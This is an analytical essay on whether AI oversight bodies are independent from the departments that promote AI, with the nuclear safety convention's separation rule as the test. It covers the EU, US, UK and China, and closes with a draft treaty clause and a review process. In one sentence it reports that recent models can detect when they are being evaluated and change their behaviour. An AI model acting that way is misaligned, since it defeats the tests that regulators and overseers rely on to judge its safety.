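*Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, by three former NRC chairs (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025), points out that one of the May 2025 orders also allows reactors on Energy and Defense Department land without any NRC review. If one of these reactors counts as a civil nuclear power plant, the Energy Department would be both its promoter and its regulator, much like the old Atomic Energy Commission. The United States could answer that they are test or military reactors, which the Convention does not cover. ASNR reports that France, Japan and Canada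 have suggested that the parties discuss which types of reactor the Convention's definition includes, though they gave new technology, not American policy, as their reason.

The rule is harder to apply to the president, because a head of government is not obviously a body concerned with promoting nuclear energy. But this White House has set a target for nuclear capacity, and a spokesperson told Camacho that regulation had "stifled" nuclear energy for decades. On the broad reading, its review of the NRC's rules is therefore probably a form of promotion. The IAEA's standards would cover White House pressure whether or not it counts as promotion, but they do not bind the United States.

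The power to dismiss commissioners does not by itself breach Article 8, which has no rule on dismissal. But the Supreme Court's ruling would not excuse a breach, because a state generally cannot use its own constitution to justify breaking a treaty. If American law no longer allows commissioners to be protected from removal, the government still has to keep the functions effectively separate by some other means.

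Licensing deadlines mostly fall outside Article 8(2). Congress has also demanded faster licensing, and a reasonable time limit can make a regulator better organised without dictating its decisions. The three former chairs object that the limits apply even to designs that raise new safety problems. A deadline is a management tool if the NRC can refuse an application or extend the review when staff still have doubts, but it determines the outcome if officials believe they must approve once time runs out. The better treaty argument is under Article 8(1), which requires adequate staff, because an agency with more applications, shorter deadlines and several hundred fewer people may not have enough.

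### Who should control the regulator

Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve accept that the NRC could work more efficiently and say it was already changing, but they object to political control. Macfarlane later told Camacho that an agency is not independent when the White House or other agencies tell it "how to do its business".

Stein thinks this debate overlooks how political the NRC has always been. Presidents have chosen commissioners to tighten rules, loosen them or stop a waste site in Nevada. The White House approves the NRC's budget requests, and Congress once forced the agency to withdraw a policy on very small radiation risks. Individual commissioners have also blocked decisions by not voting. Since 2019 the commissioners had taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, against an internal standard of 18 to 60 days, and no president had removed a commissioner for these delays.

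These facts support stronger supervision but not removal at will. The statute already allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner for neglecting the job. Appointing a commissioner also gives a president less control than being able to fire one, because a commissioner with a fixed term can act against the wishes of the president who appointed them.

Stein's own argument also gives reasons to worry about later events, because it relies on layers of independence inside the agency, especially the career staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The staff has since shrunk. In November 2026 the NRC limited the committee's reviews to new designs and other issues that matter most for safety, partly to meet the president's deadlines, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chair, Greg Halnon,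 supported the change, and experts may well do better work if they skip routine cases. But someone now has to decide which cases are routine, whereas the committee used to review them all.

Nieh rejects the claim that the agency has lost its independence. Nieh told a conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation", and that the NRC agreed with the administration about faster licensing but had not compromised on safety (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The distinction is sound, and the IAEA's standards also expect a regulator to talk to its government. Yet a chair whom the president can dismiss would probably say this whether or not it was true. If the NRC refused or delayed a project that the White House wanted, that would be better evidence of its independence.

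There is some evidence that the faster process works. In November the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at a chemical plant in Texas on its 18-month schedule, after staff finished the safety review a month early. This shows that the agency can meet a deadline, but it will take much longer to learn whether the reviewers missed anything. The reactors still need a separate licence to operate.

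The case for presidential control is partly about democracy. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that officials should answer to the president and the president to the voters, and that agencies independent of the president often answer to Congress instead. Voters who want cheaper electricity or lower emissions can reasonably ask why five unelected commissioners may hinder those goals. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator, told a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing (2026) that the NRC should prove that it "will not be an obstacle" to reliable, clean power.

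Accountability to voters works best when results arrive before the next election. A speaker at the February meeting said that if today's decisions caused a safety problem years later, the people who made them would have left government. Voters would notice a delayed reactor much sooner than a weak inspection programme. The promised benefit is also uncertain. According to Camacho, safety advocates say the country has built so few reactors because of cheap natural gas, a lack of financing and other factors outside the NRC's control. Ed Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the overhaul an experiment that would test whether regulation had been the obstacle. The wait for the fusion rule shows that White House control can slow the NRC down.

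The Regulatory Review article goes further and says that accidents are now more likely unless the NRC, the industry, insurers or Congress do more to prevent them. The argument, which is based on incentives, is reasonable, but nobody has measured such an increase, and serious accidents are too rare for a few years of data to show one. One of the former officials at the February meeting saw no immediate danger and worried more about later problems.

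Another speaker thought the nuclear industry might come to regret the precedent. A president who opposed nuclear power could cancel the 2025 orders and use the same control against new reactors. That president could dismiss commissioners for approving plants, and Article 8(2) would not protect them.

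## How independent AI oversight bodies must be today

No treaty in force requires a government to separate AI oversight from the promotion of AI. The nearest equivalent, a Council of Europe convention, still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The European Union's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but that rule doesn't mention promotion. Most of the Western government bodies that examine the most advanced AI models belong to departments that also want the AI industry to grow.

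### A convention that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Under Article 26 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must establish or designate "one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. These mechanisms must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

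The Council of Europe's AI convention goes further in one respect than Article 8 of the nuclear convention, which never mentions independence. The *Explanatory Report* (2024), its official commentary, defines the requirement as "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. That would cover pressure from a minister who wants to stop AI as well as from one who wants to sell it.

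But under the commentary, oversight bodies need only functional independence, and one of its examples is oversight "embedded within particular government bodies". It doesn't address whether those government bodies may also promote AI. A government could therefore put its AI regulator inside the industry ministry and argue that the regulator keeps enough distance from the minister. While the treaty was still a draft, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023), the European networks of human rights institutions and equality bodies, asked for both formal and functional independence.

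The nuclear convention's preamble supports the broad reading of Article 8, whereas here the official commentary favours a narrow one.

The convention also leaves out much of the work that AI testing bodies do. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It excludes national defence entirely, along with research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights or democracy. A government office that checks whether an unreleased model could help someone attack a power grid would probably fall outside it.

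The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By late October 2026, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. China has not signed.

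The EU's ratification made the remaining ones harder to obtain. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Its 27 member states are members, but under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), only the EU itself should become a party. The three ratifications will therefore most likely have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

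Once the convention is in force, each party must report within two years, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and private companies. The parties will decide the format, and if they don't ask about oversight bodies, a government could submit a complete report without explaining who controls its own. The parties can also recommend how to interpret the treaty, so they could later agree on a stricter meaning of "independently" without amending it.

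### National authorities under the AI Act

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act, which is already binding, requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 70*, requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties.

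The article's resource requirements are fairly demanding. Authorities must always have enough staff who understand AI, computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Governments must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the money and staff are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of national representatives, which may make recommendations. The EU's nuclear directive no longer requires regular reports like these.

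Article 70, however, is much weaker than the nuclear directive on separation. It does not ban authorities from taking instructions from promoters, give them a dedicated budget to manage themselves, or grant them the right to publish without clearance. Like the directive, it has no rule on dismissing an authority's leaders. EU lawmakers could have copied the 2014 nuclear wording when they wrote the AI Act.

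A member state can therefore designate an office of its economy ministry. The general duty of independence should still prevent the minister from dictating a decision about a particular product. But the minister could set the office's budget and choose its next director, and anyone who objected could cite only that general duty.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their AI oversight bodies. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Some had not announced their choice, and others had announced it but not put it into law.

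### The Commission's two jobs

National authorities mostly deal with AI products, such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which include the systems behind the leading chatbots. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the Commission's powers include evaluating models, demanding information and corrective measures, and imposing sanctions. The Act also allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability in the EU.

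The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which is not a separate agency. The Commission created the office by its own decision (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024) and could presumably reorganise it by another. References to the AI Office in the Act legally mean the Commission, under a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. The Act's provision on the office has two sentences, which cover building expertise and member states' cooperation but do not mention independence (European Commission, *Article 64*).

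The European AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it. Its founding tasks include enforcing the AI Act and helping to foster policies that bring the benefits of AI to society and the economy, according to the extract in AALEP's *The European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The European Commission lists six units, including ones for regulation and compliance, AI safety, and innovation. According to EUbusiness, one unit funds research and coordinates a programme to stimulate the development of generative models, while another encourages companies to adopt AI and helps set up "AI Factories". *The European AI Office*, an official EU page on data.europa.eu, describes the whole office's mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future".

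More than 40 of the office's 140-plus staff work in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a substantial number of specialists, but they share a head and a parent department with colleagues whose job is to help AI companies succeed. If the safety unit wanted to restrict a model that the innovation unit was counting on, the people settling the disagreement would be responsible for both units.

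Of the bodies considered here, the European Commission most closely resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose commissioners had the final say on both promotion and safety. But the AEC was trying to get a particular kind of reactor built, whereas the European Commission promotes European AI while regulating many American companies. This could make it too strict with foreign companies and too lenient with European ones. Even if it treated everyone fairly, a company facing a large fine could plausibly accuse it of protecting European competitors.

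The Commission has some protection from outside pressure. The EU treaties require it to be independent and forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the office to dangerous models, a little like the American committee on reactor safeguards. But these protections don't separate promoting AI from regulating it inside the Commission. The Commission could take a member state to court for regulating its nuclear plants through a division of a ministry that promotes nuclear power, if that division took the minister's orders.

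### Two institutes that test

The United States and the United Kingdom both have government institutes that test advanced models. Neither can forbid anything.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to *EU AI Office*, a page on the online reference site Longterm Wiki. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and changed its mission. Besides testing models for security risks, it must now guard American technology against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. This new task is a form of promotion, so CAISI has its own conflict of interest in addition to the one it inherits from the Commerce Department.

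CAISI has no statute of its own. Companies give it their models by agreement, and no law prevents the department from replacing its director or closing it.

The British AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In January 2025 that department also published the government's plan to expand computing power for AI and get more organisations to use AI. The government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute, far more than its American counterpart started with. But like its American counterpart, the institute has no statute, relies on companies' consent, and has a head whom the department can replace.

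*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, partly on whether anyone outside the company has adequate authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system. It classes the British institute as "pre-deployment evaluation" and the EU's Act as comprehensive regulation. The nuclear convention makes a similar distinction, because Article 2 requires a regulatory body to have legal authority to grant licences. Neither institute is a regulator under that definition, so a rule copied word for word from Article 8 would not apply to them.

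A testing body needs some independence even if it has no power to ban a model. Suppose an institute finds that a popular domestic model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The department could delay the report, soften its summary, or tell the institute to test something else next time. The most important safeguards are therefore control over what it tests and the right to publish its full findings, or at least to pass them to someone who can act on them.

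Comparisons between countries' models raise a similar problem. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI's parent department wants American companies to sell more AI abroad, so foreign governments have a reason to discount the finding, though it may well be right.

### Three American bills, one department

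Members of Congress want to add legal powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), they had three major proposals as of 4 December 2026, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models, and each would give the government a way to block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

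The Commerce Department promotes the AI industry. Its statutory duty is to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, and under a 2025 executive order it must run a programme for exporting American AI. It also controls exports of advanced chips, which has sometimes cost American companies a lot of money and shows that it can refuse an industry something valuable. But it refuses exports for reasons of national security, often with other departments involved, and it would find it harder to hold back a domestic product that it was also trying to sell abroad.

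The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, shows how little protection an AI regulator might have for its independence. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the companies' reports and license private organisations to check them. After consulting the Under Secretary, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model, even one it used only internally.

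*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office's only basis was a single line in the bill's definitions section. The Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary, although every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The bill authorised no money and gave the office no special power to hire experts. It required conflict-of-interest rules only for the private checkers.

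Under that version, the Secretary could suspend a model and so would have been part of the regulator, just as an energy minister who signs reactor licences is part of the nuclear regulator. Because the Secretary would also have been responsible for AI exports, the arrangement would not meet even the narrow reading of Article 8(2).

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given the work to CAISI. It would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to the LessWrong post, the draft also authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale. CAISI could have used that money to hire people able to argue with the companies' engineers, but the Secretary would still have chosen its director.

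Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing under the Energy Department rather than Commerce (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Energy has less of a duty to promote American software, but its laboratories are large users of AI, and Article 8(2) requires separation from users as well as promoters. The department's influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has also caused much concern since 2025.

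Congress will struggle to protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal, wherever in government it places the agency. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* suggests that a president may remove almost anyone who makes and enforces binding rules. Congress can still decide whether the regulator's head reports to the Commerce Secretary.

### China

China's regulators can forbid companies from offering generative AI services to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the country's 2023 rules on generative AI with six other bodies, including the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission. A company generally has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot to the public, and the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

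China might meet the requirement on the narrow reading, because the Cyberspace Administration is separate from the industry ministry. It probably fails on the broad reading, because bodies that promote AI jointly issued the rules, and all of them answer to the same party and state leadership, which has made AI a national priority. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes China's AI plans as combining technical supervision with industrial promotion, and presents this as a strength.

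The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led that report, and Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed. The institute does research and has no known regulatory powers. There is little good evidence in English on how Chinese officials resolve conflicts between safety and growth. Rost left China out of the comparison, lacking the Chinese needed to read its rules.

### The nuclear test applied

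The table compares each body with both readings of Article 8(2) and some of the IAEA's safeguards. The answers on separation are hypothetical for the two testing institutes, because the article covers only regulators.

| | EU national authorities | European Commission (AI Office) | CAISI | Proposed US regulator (FRONTIER Act, July version) | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration of China |
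|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can forbid a model or product | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through the Secretary | No | Yes |
| Separate on the narrow reading | Depends on the state | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| Separate on the broad reading | Depends on the state | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Basis in legislation | Yes | Yes | No | One line | No | Yes |
| Who controls its money | National law decides | The Commission, within the EU budget | Commerce, within what Congress grants | No funding clause | Its parent department | Unclear |
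| Who can replace its head | National law decides | The Commission | Commerce | Commerce | Its parent department | Party and state leaders |

The EU's national authorities and the Commission both have a binding duty of independence. But the Commission's duty doesn't require it to separate its two jobs, and the national authorities have the smallest role in overseeing the most advanced models. National law determines how the national authorities are funded and whether their heads are protected from dismissal. None of the other bodies has a budget from a clearly neutral source or a head with known protection from dismissal.

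The table describes legal arrangements, so like an IAEA mission that reads statutes, it doesn't show how officials act in practice. Officials in any of these bodies may be quite willing to displease their ministers. A body could also do well on every row and still lack the experts to understand a new model.

### The case for a promoting department

There is a reasonable argument for putting AI oversight in a department that promotes AI. A testing institute without legal powers depends on companies to hand over unreleased models and explain how they work, and companies are more likely to do that for a department that wants them to succeed. But a company can respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be lenient. Legal powers to demand access would remove most of this problem and would also weaken most of the argument for putting oversight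 in such a department.

Expertise is a better reason. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and the job is getting harder because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. NIST already specialises in measurement. An independent agency starting from nothing might spend its first years relying on the companies' own figures. Congressional staff had a similar worry about recruitment when they advised against splitting the AEC in the 1950s.

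The argument is weaker if the department promoting AI can't keep its experts either. The LessWrong post describes CAISI as sidelined and under-resourced, and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, recently left. Even so, it expresses doubt that a new office in the same department would do better.

Speed matters more for AI than for reactors because companies release new models every few months. Brazil took about four years after passing the law to get its separate nuclear regulator working. The July FRONTIER Act gave the new Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, and the LessWrong post argues that finding someone for the job and building the office would use up much of that time.

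The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed rule requiring assessments before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

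These are good reasons to start with the experts a government already has, but much weaker reasons to let the department's head decide which models to block. When Congress abolished the AEC, it moved the agency's regulatory work to the NRC. A government could likewise move its AI testers to a separate regulator, or leave them where they are and give the final decision to someone who isn't responsible for selling AI. If the testers stay, they need a guarantee that their findings will reach the decision-maker unedited, and none of the legal arrangements described here clearly provides one.

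## Whether a treaty clause and peer reviews could work for AI oversight

Researchers have proposed several international agreements on AI, and many draw on nuclear governance. Most of these borrow from the system that checks whether states are building nuclear weapons. Very few use the Convention on Nuclear Safety, although it is the nuclear treaty that deals with regulators who answer to the bodies that promote nuclear energy.

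### The nuclear model that most proposals copy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that propose international institutions often discuss an "IAEA for AI", usually an agency that would set standards and verify that states follow them. Some works draw on the regulation of nuclear power plants, but Hatz groups these under domestic safety regulation. The Convention fits neither group well because it is an international agreement about domestic regulators, and Hatz's discussion does not mention it. Zeng and colleagues cite it in a footnote as an example of how the IAEA helps countries build capacity.

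The IAEA serves both nuclear systems, but they work differently. To prevent the spread of weapons, its inspectors visit nuclear sites and check that a country's nuclear material matches its declarations. They have to allow for the possibility that the government might be cheating, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. The Convention assumes that governments want safe reactors but may be tempted to hurry or save money, and it leaves inspection to national regulators. Reviewers have to judge a regulator's independence from documents and interviews, mostly with the government's cooperation, whereas weapons inspectors can weigh the uranium.

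The weapons model appeals to people who worry that a rival state will secretly build a dangerous AI system. It also suits computer chips, which inspectors could count much as they count nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules on the most advanced models, and would let only compliant states import the best chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes extra scrutiny in cases such as a mismatch between a developer's computing and its declared work, or a missed scheduled report.

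*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would regulate models above a computing power threshold. Government AI institutes would evaluate these models, and auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to pause the model's development.

The plan depends on institutes being free to report what they find, but its provisions do not require that freedom. A minister could get a model released without defying the treaty by influencing an institute inside the minister's own department.

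Belfield's agency would have a conflict like the IAEA's, because it would promote AI research and share the benefits while also monitoring compliance. But an agency whose certificates determined who could buy chips would have more power than the IAEA, so there would be more reason to separate promotion from monitoring.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the Convention. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, instead of companies or models, after checking whether they had put the agreed standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Other countries could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Assessors might well examine a regulator's independence, because a regulator that a trade minister can overrule would struggle to prove that it enforces rules reliably,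 but making independence an explicit requirement would be safer.

### A draft clause

An AI version of Article 8 could read as follows:

> 1. Each Party shall establish by law one or more oversight bodies that together have the authority, expertise, staff and money to evaluate covered AI systems and to suspend their development or use.
> 2. Each Party shall ensure an effective separation between the functions of these oversight bodies and those of any body that promotes, develops or buys covered AI systems. Each Party shall protect the oversight bodies' decisions from undue influence from any source.
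> 3. An authority that does not promote AI shall set each oversight body's budget, after the body has published an estimate of its needs.
> 4. The head of each oversight body shall serve a fixed term. The government may end the term early only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and shall publish its reasons.
> 5. Each oversight body may publish its findings without anyone's permission. It may withhold details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but shall disclose that it has done so.

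The first two paragraphs adapt the nuclear text. The other three fill gaps in it.

| Phrase | Nuclear precedent | Effect on AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| "by law" | IAEA requirements; Article 8 lets a state "establish or designate" a body | The American and British institutes would need statutes |
| "one or more oversight bodies that together" | "Any body or bodies" in Article 2 | Protects a testing institute as well as the regulator that acts on its results |
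| "authority, expertise, staff and money" | Article 8(1) | A state would have to add experts as models became harder to test |
| "suspend their development or use" | Powers to suspend or revoke a licence | Works even where developers need no licence |
| "covered AI systems" | The Convention's limit to civil power plants | The parties would have to agree on a definition and keep it current |
| "shall ensure" | Replaces "take the appropriate steps" | A government could not excuse a failure by pointing to its efforts |
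| "effective separation" | Article 8(2) | Guidelines should adopt the broad reading, to avoid repeating the nuclear dispute |
| "promotes, develops or buys" | "Promotion or utilization" | Covers large government customers |
| "undue influence from any source" | The Euratom directive since 2014 | Also covers a minister who wants to stop AI |
| Budget | The IAEA guide GSG-12, which only recommends a neutral authority | A commerce department could not set its own AI regulator's budget |
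| Fixed term and dismissal | None in Article 8; Canadian law is similar | The United States probably could not promise all of it |
| Publication | The Euratom directive since 2014 | A department could not hold back an embarrassing test result |

The word "buys" replaces "utilization" because nearly every ministry uses AI. Keeping a nuclear regulator out of bodies that use nuclear energy rules out only a few, such as a ministry that owns a power company. The same rule for AI would leave almost nowhere in government to put the regulator. Even "buys" is rather broad, so the parties might limit it to departments with large contracts for the most advanced systems.

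Armed forces are the hardest customers for the clause to deal with. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. Separate rules for these uses are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. The clause could leave out systems that the military builds for itself, as the Convention leaves out military reactors. But if the army buys a commercial model, the clause should still prevent the defence ministry from deciding whether that model is safe enough for the public. The definition of civilian AI that Trager and colleagues use would keep the model in scope, since it excludes only systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes.

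Computing power is the most commonly proposed measure for deciding which AI systems to cover, but there is little agreement on the threshold. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, regulation starts anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any threshold will also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. The definition therefore belongs in an annex that the parties can change by vote, since changing the treaty itself might require new ratifications.

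After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the United States probably could not accept the rule on dismissal in full. It could still join with a reservation to most of the paragraph, promising only that a president would publish the reasons for a dismissal. An American regulator would then have less protection than others.

### Who would have to join

A broad AI treaty could be useful even though few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. Of the nuclear Convention's 98 parties, 61 have no nuclear plants. They have good reason to belong, since a neighbour's accident could contaminate their land, and membership entitles them to question the neighbour about its regulator. A country that only uses foreign AI models has a similar interest in how the developer's government oversees them.

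Including countries that have no nuclear industry has limits. None of the 13 parties that sent no report for the 2026 nuclear review meeting had nuclear plants. Officials who have never regulated a reactor may also find it hard to challenge those who have. A large AI treaty could have many members that depend on the results but very few that could check them.

The Convention could not enter into force until 17 states with reactors had ratified it. No comparable number would work for AI, because hardly any leading developers are outside the United States and China. A treaty that did not require either country to ratify could enter into force with few leading developers to regulate, but requiring both would let either one block it.

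Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both countries to be effective, which is surely true of an agreement to pause dangerous models. But a clause on regulators could do some good with fewer members. If Japan, Britain and the EU all separated AI regulation from AI promotion, each would make better decisions about which foreign models to allow at home. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and admit others later. An existing group would give reluctant governments something to join, though they might resent rules they had no part in writing.

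### What each part would need

The nuclear system relies on national regulators with legal powers. The EU and China have such regulators for AI, but the US and UK have no statutory AI regulator, only institutes that can test AI systems. A review programme could begin with these testing bodies, but it would examine whether they can speak freely, since they make no regulatory decisions.

Shared standards are harder to set for AI safety than for the independence of regulators. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers still regard model testing as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the results a lot, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. But the IAEA's rules on who sets a regulator's budget, or whether it can advise the government freely, hardly depend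 on how a reactor works, so governments could adapt them for AI now.

The field's immaturity affects independence indirectly, because a regulator has little to cite when a minister asks it to back down. The nuclear rule that the operator must satisfy the regulator would be hard to apply strictly to AI. Some researchers want AI developers to prove similarly that their systems are safe, but concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. A regulator that demanded such proof would have to stop every advanced model, and the government would soon overrule it.

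A more workable standard would specify in advance what evidence justifies a suspension. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests designing tests that would clearly convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. If the regulator had announced beforehand that it would act on a certain result, the minister would find it harder to call the suspension arbitrary.

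National reports would be the easiest part to copy. In the nuclear system, a treaty requires governments to report by a fixed deadline, using common guidelines. EU governments already have to report every two years on whether their AI authorities have enough money and staff, and the Council of Europe's convention will require reports once it is in force. Governments still need a common set of questions about who appoints the regulator's head, who sets its budget and whether a minister has overruled a decision. They could agree on these questions without a treaty. A national audit office, not the regulator, should answer the question about ministers.

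Nobody runs review missions for AI regulators. IAEA missions rely on a long self-assessment, access to officials and documents, and agreed standards to cite. Outsiders have started to review AI companies, and their experience shows how secrecy could limit a review of AI regulators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, got extensive access, but Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

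A mission to a regulator would need access to fewer secrets. The reviewers would want budgets, appointment rules and the files on a few difficult decisions, and only the files would contain much about how a model works. They could read the files in the regulator's office and, like METR, publish a list of what they had to leave out. Trager and colleagues make a related argument for certifying countries. If national regulators deal with the companies, international officials have fewer chances to learn technical secrets and pass them to a rival.

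Rivalry between countries would still be an obstacle. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Comparing rules on dismissal requires much less trust. But China and the United States would probably not let each other's officials read their regulators' files. Each could accept reviewers from countries such as Singapore or Brazil, if enough of them were qualified.

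The nuclear system can draw its reviewers from dozens of regulators, while the pool for AI is smaller and different. According to Scholefield and colleagues, by early 2025 the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had AI safety institutes or something similar, and five Chinese institutions together did comparable work. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have some experience of working across borders.

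People from these institutes know how to test a model, but many have never issued an order that cost a company money. A review team could add officials from nuclear, aviation or banking regulators, who can recognise political pressure without understanding AI. A few AI specialists would judge whether the regulator's staff knew enough to challenge a developer's engineers.

The Convention's secretariat is the IAEA, which was nearly 40 years old when the treaty took effect. AI oversight has several candidates for a secretariat but no obvious choice. According to Zeng and colleagues, the OECD has published principles on AI and launched an international partnership, the UN has decided to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on governance, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The OECD could probably start quickest because it already runs peer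 reviews on other subjects, but China is not a member. The UN includes almost every country, so its reviews would be more legitimate, but agreeing on their wording would take longer.

Trager and colleagues also want their proposed organisation to monitor companies for countries that cannot afford their own experts. This would help small states a great deal, but the organisation could not impartially certify those states, because it would be judging its own work. A separate team, or preferably a separate body, would have to certify them.

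### Ten doublings between meetings

The Convention's parties meet every 36 months, which suits reactors that run for decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, that the length of task AI models can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by the time a skilled person would need for the task. At that pace, it would double ten times between meetings, an increase of about 1,000-fold.

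| Interval | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 7.5 months, from a nuclear National Report to the meeting | 2.1 | About 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| 36 months, a full nuclear review cycle | 10 | About 1,000 times |

Even the wait between a report and the review meeting would be a problem. A regulator could truthfully report that its staff were able to test the latest models, but those models would be out of date by the time other states discussed the report.

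The thousandfold figure is an extrapolation, and small errors in the doubling time make a large difference over ten doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data on task length and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though the task lengths were less certain than the trend. A 10 percent error either way in the 3.6-month doubling time would give growth of between about 550 and 2,200 times.

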